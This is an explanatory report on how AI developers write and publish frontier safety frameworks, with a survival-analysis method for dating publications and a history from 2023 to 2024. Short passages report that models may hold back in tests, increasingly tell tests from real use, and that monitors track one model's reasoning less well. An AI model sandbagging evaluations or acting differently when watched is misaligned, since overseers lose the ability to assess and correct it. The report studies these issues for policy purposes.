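# When AI developers published frontier safety frameworks, and which did not, 2023 to 2026

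## What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most advanced models. These risks could kill many people or do damage on a national scale, and include help with biological weapons and large automated cyberattacks. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework. Four more joined them later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one.

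Publishing a framework was initially voluntary but is now a legal duty for some developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the bargain behind the law: because companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar schemes. Other capable developers went years without publishing a framework. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that was long the best-known developer without one, released a policy only on 3 December 2026.

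### The parts of a framework

The core of most frameworks is a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will put certain protections in place before going further.

The developer starts by choosing risk domains. METR, the nonprofit model evaluator that introduced the idea of such documents in 2023, compared the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three most common domains were biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. The choice varies widely. Google DeepMind covers five domains, including models that manipulate people. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, covers only biology and cyberattack. Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells to businesses, instead lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

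For each domain, the developer then sets a capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do for the risk to become serious. Most thresholds are described in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology when it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar first level, for models that significantly help people with basic technical training. Its second level is for models that could replace the scarce specialists (Anthropic has in mind a pool of hundreds) a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. xAI and the coding start-up Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which outsiders can check more easily.

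Evaluations test how close a model is to a threshold. In biology, they include trials of how much a model helps novices, and long-form questions used to compare the model with experts. The hard part is elicitation, which means getting the model to show everything it can do, because a model that refuses or holds back in a test looks safer than it is. Elicitation has become harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

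One kind of safeguard governs how people use the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who gets access, and monitoring for abuse. The other protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy.

Many frameworks also set conditions for stopping a model's release or further development. These conditions can be weaker than they appear. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, arguing that if one developer paused alone, rivals with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote had always made the promise conditional on what competitors did, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still think the change makes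 it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks.

Internal governance rules specify who makes decisions under a framework and who checks compliance. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm.

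METR's count from December 2025 shows how far the twelve documents share these parts. It predates Anthropic's change on pausing.

| Part | Frameworks that contain it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
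| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | none |

Six of the twelve had all nine parts. Cohere's had four.

### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went through the whole sequence. OpenAI sets two levels in each domain, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model is at the Critical level if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe threat, and it needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

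InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits for them. OpenAI had already warned that the model might reach the Critical level, and it ran further evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. That conclusion made stronger safeguards compulsory, and OpenAI then decided to release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access first for a limited set of organizations and, over the following days, for paying ChatGPT users and through the company's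 programming interface.

OpenAI released the model under the framework's highest level, which set conditions for release, and judged for itself whether it had met them. That judgement is harder to take on trust because monitoring is among the safeguards, and InfoQ reports that OpenAI's system card for Astra records a substantial decline in how well monitors can follow the model's written reasoning.

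Also on 1 September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. It placed the model above the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons and below the second, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic then released Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, to everyone, but gave only vetted users direct access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 because, according to that model's *System Card* (2026), it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the second threshold.

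A company can also declare a threshold met without any model having passed a test. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that it can plausibly attribute to automation. Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year (three times the compute, used three times as efficiently), it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a doubled year. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold, because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had reported in a system card that its newest released model was below the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sees no contradiction and defends the use of forecasts, because benchmark trends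 show faster progress only after the research has happened. But Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts for outsiders to assess them.

### Documents that resemble a framework

Many disputes over whether a company has a framework are really disputes over what sort of document it has published.

A model card, or system card, describes what testers tried on one model, what they found, and what protections the company had added by the time of release. The two Anthropic cards above are examples. A company can publish a detailed card for every model and still have no framework, because readers had no way to look up in advance which test results would change the decision to release a model.

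A statement of principles sets out a company's aims but doesn't specify what the company will measure or how it will respond to the results. One example is the ten Dumfries House Principles on "responsible development" from December 2026, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have signed, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A general AI ethics policy is usually longer and more practical, with rules on fairness, privacy and transparency for all of a company's AI products. It counts as a frontier safety framework only if it also covers severe risks from the most advanced models.

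Any count of frameworks needs a stated rule for borderline documents. Requiring capability thresholds, for example, would remove Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA from METR's list and leave nine frameworks. The new laws also complicate counting because one company may now have two documents. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework.

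### Compute, open weights and capable developers

Lawmakers usually decide which developers need a framework by looking first at training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. One operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is a FLOP. For a standard language model there is a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the European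 Union's AI Act and below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the calculation, so a very large model can still fall below both thresholds.

The amount of compute used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues note that a growing share of the improvement in recent models has come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

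An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. This matters for frameworks because the safeguards in the Astra and Fable cases depend on the company's control of access. Filters, user vetting and monitoring work while requests pass through the developer's systems. Once somebody else has the weights, the developer can't see what that person does with the model, take it back, or prevent further training that removes its refusals. Protecting the weights against theft also becomes pointless. An open-weight developer must therefore rely mostly on what it does before release, when it can test the model, alter it, or decide not to publish the weights.

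A non-publisher is any capable developer that has not published a framework, whether or not it promised one. A developer counts as capable when its models come near the abilities described in published thresholds. Signs of this include training compute close to the thresholds set in law, and performance close to that of models whose developers thought extra safeguards were necessary. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a rival has a model of similar ability but no published framework, outsiders do not know whether it would run such tests or how it would respond to a bad result, though it may well test in private.

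### What a publication date measures

The date of first publication is a crude measure, but it is public, precise to the day, and means roughly the same thing for a company in California as for one in Seoul or Hangzhou. It is also often easy to check. For example, Anthropic (2026) keeps a page with the versions of its policy, their effective dates and marked-up changes. Dates also show how the practice spread. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with a framework in September 2024, and METR counted twelve companies fifteen months later.

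A framework's publication date does not show how thorough it is, however. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Even a framework combining the best provision from the twelve on each criterion would have scored only a little over half. SaferAI meant the standard to be aspirational, so the scores mainly show how far the frameworks are from those of industries with decades of practice.

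Early publishers did not always score higher. Google DeepMind was among the first three to publish but scored 20%, slightly below Meta and further below G42, which both published later. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The scores also do not measure developers' conduct. SaferAI observes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. The date of first publication does not show a framework's quality, its developer's conduct, or later revisions such as Anthropic's removal of the pause.

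Publication dates can help assess three possible explanations for why some developers published late or not at all. The first is that some developers lacked the specialists and money to write a framework and run the tests. The second is that companies published only when their own governments pressed them to. The third is that a company that gives away its model weights, or sells narrow tools to other businesses, may gain little from promising to control how people use its models.

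## How publication is dated and counted

By December 2025, eight of the twenty signatories (the companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments) had not published a framework, so they have no publication date. Leaving them out would limit a study of delay to companies that eventually published. Entering the day of the last check as their date would be worse, because they did not publish on that day. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they handle it with survival analysis. The method suits any event that can happen to each subject only once. Political scientists call it event-history analysis and use it to study when governments adopt a policy.

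### From state lotteries to frameworks

Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, asked why some US states set up lotteries before others. Earlier studies compared the year each state adopted a policy with the state's wealth or politics at one fixed time. That works badly when adoptions stretch over decades, because it means explaining a decision from the 1980s by what the state was like in the 1960s. Berry and Berry instead divided the record into state-years, and for each one recorded whether the state adopted a lottery, along with its finances, elections and neighbours at that time.

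The event in the study is a state's first adoption of a lottery. The study period starts in 1964, when New Hampshire became the first state to adopt one, on the reasoning that no state had a real chance of adopting before somebody had seriously considered the idea. The risk set is the group of states that could still adopt in a given year. New Hampshire leaves it after one year, and a state with no lottery by 1986, when the data end, stays in it throughout. Such a state is a censored case, meaning that its adoption date, if it ever has one, falls after the data end. The hazard is the probability that a state in the risk set adopts during the year.

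The main model used 857 state-years from the 48 continental states, and only about 3% of those state-years included an adoption. States were more likely to adopt a lottery in years when they elected a governor, when incomes were higher, and when more of their neighbours already had one. They were less likely to adopt where more people belonged to fundamentalist churches. Contrary to prediction, states where a single party held the governorship and both legislative houses adopted less readily than divided ones. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) credit the method with speeding the field's shift from studying which states are innovative in general to studying what drives the adoption of a particular policy.

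This approach applies fairly directly to AI companies. The event is a developer's first publication of a framework. The clock can start on 21 May 2024, when the UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the risk set then consists of the signatories that have not yet published a framework. A firm that signs in 2025 can't have kept or broken the commitments in 2024, so it should join the risk set only on the day it signs.

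Censoring needs more care with companies than with states. Standard methods assume that a subject who drops out is as likely to have the event later as one who stays. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) warn in *Survival Analysis Part I* that these methods fail when this is untrue, for example when patients leave a trial because the drug is making them ill. Similarly, a company that gives up training large models stops being a candidate for publication, for reasons that also make a framework less likely. Treating it as a company that hasn't published yet would overstate how many more frameworks to expect.

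### The two formulas

The Kaplan-Meier estimate gives the share of a group that has not yet had the event. For frameworks, it is the share of companies still unpublished at time t:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all publication dates tᵢ up to and including t

Here tᵢ is the i-th date on which at least one company published, dᵢ is the number of companies that published on that date, and nᵢ is the number in the risk set just before it. S starts at 1. Each factor is the share of the remaining companies that did not publish on a given publication date, and the product of the factors is the share that did not publish on any of those dates. If observation of a company ends before it publishes, the company counts in nᵢ until then, so its partial record still contributes.

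Timing can matter much more than final totals. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example, 81% of the patients who had radiotherapy alone relapsed, against 69% of those who also had chemotherapy. The median time to relapse, where S(t) falls to one half, was 232 days in the first group and 402 in the second.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate describes a group without explaining anything about it. To ask whether some feature of a company speeds up publication, statisticians usually turn to the Cox model:

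h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(bx)

The hazard h(t) is the rate at which companies still without a framework publish one at time t. The variable x is a feature of the company, for example 1 if its home government requires a framework and 0 if not. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the rate for a company with x = 0. It can vary over time in any pattern, so the model can account for a burst of publications around a summit deadline. The coefficient b measures the effect of x, and exp is the exponential function. If b were 0.7, then exp(0.7) ≈ 2, and companies required to have a framework would publish at about twice the rate of the others. With several features, bx becomes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and so on.

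The model treats this ratio as constant over time. Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part III*, found that it was not constant in their ovarian cancer data, where some effects faded with time. A legal duty would change the ratio more abruptly, because the duty has no force before its start date. One remedy is to let x change from 0 to 1 on that date.

### What counts as a publication

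Clark and colleagues advise choosing an event that nobody can misclassify, such as death from any cause instead of death from one disease. Publication of a framework can be misclassified, so the coding rule has to be explicit. The publication date is the day a developer first makes public, in its own name, a document that meets the definition of a framework and covers the developer's own models.

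METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is the best starting point for applying the rule because METR has published several editions. The first, from August 2024, compared the documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 edition listed the same twelve companies as the December edition. A company on the March list had published by March, but the list does not give the exact date. METR also updates its links as companies revise their documents, so a link may lead to a version dated long after first publication.

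The date on a document can be misleading. The version of Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* now online (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) is marked "Applicable from August 2025", but Nvidia was already on METR's list in March. Using the cover date would place Nvidia's publication at least four months too late.

xAI's first document was a draft. The file that METR linked in March 2025 has 20 February 2025 in its name, ten days after the Paris summit opened, though a file name alone cannot settle whether an earlier copy was already online. By December METR had dropped the word "draft". A draft counts here from its own date if its content meets the definition, because outsiders can read it and hold the company to it. In xAI's case the final version was not much firmer. The draft described procedures that "could be used" to manage risk, and the final version described ones that xAI "may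 utilize". Of METR's nine common parts, the draft had five and the final version six: xAI had added conditions for halting deployment and provisions on accountability, but METR no longer credited it with a timetable for tests. Some readers will still think that a company which calls its document a draft has not yet delivered, so the curve below appears with both dates.

IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. In response to the Seoul commitments, IBM published a newsroom post about its AI governance, and Samsung published a safety framework centred on AI that runs on its devices. METR mentions these only in a footnote, as "similar documents", and gives no reason for keeping them off its main list. Their exclusion is debatable, since the list includes Cohere, whose framework concentrates on risks to its business customers. The main count here still follows METR, because one outside organization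 decided which companies to include and did so without any of the three explanations in mind. An alternative count includes both companies.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. A framework counts for the developer whose models it governs, even if a third party helped write it, as SaferAI did with the framework G42 adopted. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shanghai framework as an exemplar for other developers to adopt. Its release as a template does not count as publication by those developers, and it would count for the laboratory only if the laboratory undertook to apply the framework to its own models.

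A company might also file its full framework with a regulator and publish only a summary. The filing does not count as publication, because outsiders can't look up what the company will do. The summary counts from the day it appears if it meets the definition by itself. California's law requires developers to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework on their websites (quoted in the December edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*), so a developer can't comply by publishing only a summary.

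DeepSeek's document meets the definition, whether or not a regulator was involved. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026, with separate approvals for online services and for downloadable weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the policy names four areas of risk and sorts unreleased models into three tiers. DeepSeek's publication date is therefore 3 December, although the full internal policy may be stricter or looser than the summary.

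Revisions do not count as new events. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and only version 1.0 counts. A company that withdrew its framework would not return to the risk set, because it could not publish for the first time again. A withdrawal, or a rewrite that removed most of the content, would need a separate record.

### The curve for the signatories

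Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first frameworks before the Seoul commitments. That leaves 17 of the 20 signatories that could publish a first framework afterward.

| Publishers | In the risk set (n) | Publishing (d) | Share still unpublished, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver, 2024 | 17 | 1 | 16/17 = 0.94 |
| Magic, 2024 | 16 | 1 | 15/17 = 0.88 |
| Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft), February 2025 | 15 | 6 | 9/17 = 0.53 |
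| Nvidia, by March 2025 | 9 | 1 | 8/17 = 0.47 |

The February row, for example, multiplies 15/17 by (1 − 6/15), which gives 9/17. No company leaves observation early, so the product equals the share of companies that have not yet published a framework. The height of each step depends only on the order of events. If Naver's date were wrong by a few weeks, the step would move along the time axis, but every number in the last column would stay the same.

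Dating xAI's framework to its final version instead of its draft can move the median publication date by up to nine months, though the curve's end point stays the same. With the draft date, half of the 17 companies had published by March 2025, about ten months after Seoul. With the final date, five companies publish in February, which leaves 10/17 (0.59) without a framework, and Nvidia lowers that share to 9/17 (0.53). The curve crosses one half only when xAI lowers the share to 8/17, at some point between METR's March and December editions, which could have been as late as December.

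The table also simplifies the history of four signatories. It treats Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI as bound from May 2024, but MLex (2025) reported that they joined the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. A strict count would exclude Magic, which had published before it signed, and add the other three only in February. The risk set would then start at 13, the original sixteen minus the three early publishers, and Naver's publication would reduce the share yet to publish to 12/13. The final value depends on how many of the six February publishers came before 7 February. If all did, the share falls to 6/13 before the three newcomers enter, and Nvidia's publication then multiplies it by 8/9, giving 0.41. If none did, the newcomers are already in the risk set when the six publish, and the result is 12/13 × 9/15 × 8/9 = 0.49. The table's figure of 0.47 lies between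 the two, so the simplification makes little difference.

METR last counted the whole group in December 2025, so the curve rests on no new observations after that date. The eight signatories that had not published by then are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and they are treated as censored from that point. The estimate for December 2026 is still 0.47, because it changes only when a signatory publishes. Drawing a flat line through 2026 would imply that none of the eight published that year, which would have to be checked for each one. DeepSeek's policy adds no step to the curve because DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments.

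### Which companies belong in the count

The share of companies with a framework depends on which companies are counted as well as on what counts as a framework. The original sixteen signatories are the most consistent group, because they all made the same promise on the same day. The group of twenty is more complete, but it includes Magic, which signed after it had published, and Nvidia, which may have signed only because it had a document nearly ready. Companies that join a pledge late, when they already know whether they can meet it, tend to make compliance look better.

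Neither group includes developers that made no commitments in Seoul, and no official list of capable developers exists. Zhang and colleagues name Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance among seventeen Chinese companies that signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. Adding those four to the twenty makes a rough wider group of 24. The table shows the share that had published by December 2025 under three rules for what counts.

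| Group | METR's list | METR's list plus IBM and Samsung | Only documents with capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original signatories | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) | 8 (50%) |
| 20 signatories | 12 (60%) | 14 (70%) | 9 (45%) |
| 20 signatories and four Chinese developers | 12 (50%) | 14 (58%) | 9 (38%) |

The same documents can therefore give an adoption rate of 38% or 75%. Most of the difference comes from the rule for which documents count, which changes the rate by 20 to 25 points within each row. The choice of group changes it by 12 to 17 points. Adding all seventeen Chinese companies would have a larger effect, lowering the rate on METR's list to about a third, but many of them may not be near the frontier.

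DeepSeek's policy raises the wider group's figure to 13 of 24, or 54%, not counting anything the remaining eleven may have published in 2026. Developers in the wider group that made no commitment have no deadline, so their time at risk should start when their models become capable enough for a framework to matter, which is a matter of judgement. By the same logic, some signatories might not belong in the count. Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia has no frontier models under development, but they define such models as exceeding the most advanced ones in existence, which would exclude nearly every developer.

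### Why a dozen events cannot carry a model

There are too few events to fit a Cox model with one variable for each explanation: the company's capacity, the pressure from its home government, and its business model. A survival analysis is limited by the number of events, not the number of companies. Bradburn and colleagues cite simulations suggesting at least ten events for each variable, below which the coefficients become biased. Three variables would need thirty events, and the signatories have produced nine since Seoul.

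Waiting will not cure this. If every remaining signatory published tomorrow, the total would be seventeen.

Ten events per variable is only a rule of thumb. *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models is not simply related to events per variable* argues, from simulations on the records of almost two million patients, that this rule doesn't settle whether a sample is large enough. Berry and Berry found several clear effects with about 27 adoptions for seven variables, fewer than four per variable, so a low ratio does not make a result worthless. But their adoptions were spread over 23 years, and states faced different elections and budgets in each year. Six of the nine framework events fell in a single month, around one deadline that applied to all the companies, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about deadlines than to six separate pieces about company size or home government.

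The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are all among the eight without a framework in METR's December 2025 count. If x marks a Chinese company, no event in the data has x = 1, so the best-fitting b is minus infinity. This implies that Chinese signatories never publish, but the estimate rests on only three companies. A Chinese developer may also release open weights, have fewer safety staff than Google and answer to a different government, and there are too few cases to determine which of these kept it from publishing.

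Even the plain curve gives an imprecise estimate for companies in general. If the 17 companies are treated as a sample of similar firms, the usual 95% confidence interval around the curve's final value of 0.47 runs from about 0.23 to 0.71. As a record of what these 17 companies did, the figure has no sampling error, and its only uncertainty comes from the coding choices described above. This favours using the dates as a chronology and comparing companies closely, especially pairs that differ in one respect and are otherwise mostly similar.

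## The first three frameworks, September 2023 to May 2024

Anthropic published its framework on 19 September 2023, OpenAI on 18 December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. All three published before the Seoul commitments were made, so the deadline in those commitments cannot explain their timing. In 2023 Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the chatbot start-up Inflection AI made the same promises to the White House as those three and answered the same questions from the UK government, but none of the four had a framework on METR's list by the time of the Seoul summit.

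### An idea from model testers

In 2023 METR was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. It studied whether an AI agent could gather resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. OpenAI had let the center test early versions of GPT-4 for these abilities, and Anthropic had worked with it to test a model similar to Claude 2. Both models fell well short. But such a test is of little use unless the developer has already decided what to do if a model shows these abilities.

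METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that developers write that decision down in advance, in a responsible scaling policy. One example is a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon. If the developer can't reliably stop users from getting that help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't prevent theft of the model's weights, it should secure them as well as it can and stop developing models with such capabilities until its security is good enough.

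METR hoped this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. Both groups could agree to stop if the tests found danger and to continue if they didn't. The approach therefore depends heavily on the tests, and METR conceded that perhaps nobody would manage to build tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. METR also allowed an exception for developers with reckless competitors. A company that had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation, might keep scaling past its own limits, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

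Some readers worried that METR was offering these policies as a substitute for regulation. On 26 October, METR edited the page to say it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

METR published its page a week after Anthropic's policy, but the idea came from METR. Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the approach. METR credited much of the content to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center.

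### What the first versions promised

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy dealt with catastrophes that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2, which was for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate on its own.

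Anthropic promised that before training a level 3 model, it would have security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights. It also promised to deploy such a model only if leading experts tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it, and to pause training if its models advanced faster than these protections.

The pause depended on catching a dangerous model in time. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed to make the tests trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that almost triggered one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be at only about two-thirds of the dangerous level. Anthropic also planned tests every three months, to catch improvements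 made after the main training.

Anthropic said it published the policy because of the growing risks. It also hoped for a "race to the top", in which developers would compete to solve safety problems because solving them would allow further scaling. Adopting the policy required little of Anthropic at first. It assured customers that nothing would change for Claude, and the level 2 measures overlapped heavily with promises it had already made to the White House. The more demanding requirements applied to models it expected within a year or two.

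OpenAI (2023) also cited increasingly severe risks when it said in October that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much larger. The difference from Anthropic's policy was mostly in the name, since a footnote in that policy defined scaling to include algorithmic improvements.

The beta version in December covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each category. It would deploy a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would not develop a model further if a rating stayed at critical.

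Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul commitments. The first version set what Google calls Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and the company aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025. Three days after publishing the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) said it was doing safety work because it needed to innovate on safety and governance "as fast as we innovate on capabilities".

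The 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three frameworks set conditions for halting development as well as deployment.

### What the White House and the UK asked for

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments. Among other things, they promised to have staff and outside testers attack their models to find flaws, to protect unreleased model weights, to report on what their models could do, and to help people recognise AI-generated content.

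A company could keep all eight promises without a framework, because none required it to say in advance which test result would make it stop. The July text also applied only to models more powerful than any then available (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

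The UK government came much closer to asking for a framework. In September, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading developers to set out their policies in nine areas before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. The first was "responsible capability scaling". Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* response reproduces the question, a request for any draft or finished policy on managing more capable systems, including the conditions under which the company would consider it unsafe to continue.

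The three early publishers had helped bring about this request. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the heads of all three companies met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI. That month, all three also endorsed a public statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction.

Six companies published answers on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and Inflection's answer followed on 30 October. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that Mistral and xAI attended the summit's session on safety testing, but the government lists no answer from either company.

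In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (2023), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the first six answers against 42 practices the government had recommended, giving up to two points per practice.

| Company | Answer on capability scaling | Overall score | First framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its existing policy | 82% | September 2023 |
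| Google DeepMind | A policy in preparation | 75% | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's unfinished policy, plus a joint review board | 75% | February 2025 |
| OpenAI | A policy in preparation | 74% | December 2023 |
| Amazon | "Risk-based approaches" to evaluating its Titan models | 58% | February 2025 |
| Meta | No published policy | 48% | February 2025 |
| Inflection | Phased scaling with safety checks | not scored | none by December 2025 |

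Only Anthropic's answer meets the definition of a framework, because it cited the policy the company had published five weeks earlier. Microsoft had part of a framework. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes a Deployment Safety Board, shared with OpenAI since 2021, which reviewed any model above certain capability thresholds before release. But the response doesn't state the thresholds, so outsiders couldn't tell which models the board would review or what would lead it to refuse one.

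Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) is harder to classify. The company promised to increase the size of its models in phases and check their safety at each step. Its safety team was independent of the product teams and could delay a launch, and the company could not release a model that failed its internal standards. It had also begun investigating whether its models posed a biosecurity risk.

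METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* nevertheless lists Inflection among the signatories without a framework. Inflection's document has no capability thresholds, but that can't be the whole reason, because METR counts three frameworks that also have none. A stronger reason is that Inflection's standards for blocking a launch concern harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct and explicit content. The document lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as a subject for more testing, but doesn't specify which result would stop a launch or a training run. It therefore doesn't meet this report's definition of a framework.

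Whether to count Inflection's document is a close call, because Cohere's framework, which METR counts, also deals largely with everyday harms. Counting it would make Inflection the second company to publish, ahead of OpenAI, and would lower the final value of the signatories' curve from 8/17 (0.47) to 7/16 (0.44).

Of the six companies that answered on 27 October, four had neither a scaling policy of their own nor a finished one to point to, and a fifth, Microsoft, pointed to one that OpenAI was still writing. Some observers at the time used a much looser standard, by which Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were not late. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary on the Bletchley meeting, credited all the biggest labs, "even Meta", with substantive safety policies of the kind sometimes called responsible scaling policies.

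### Who kept the White House promises

Wang and colleagues checked how far companies had kept the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies (Apple had joined in July 2024), using only what each company had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

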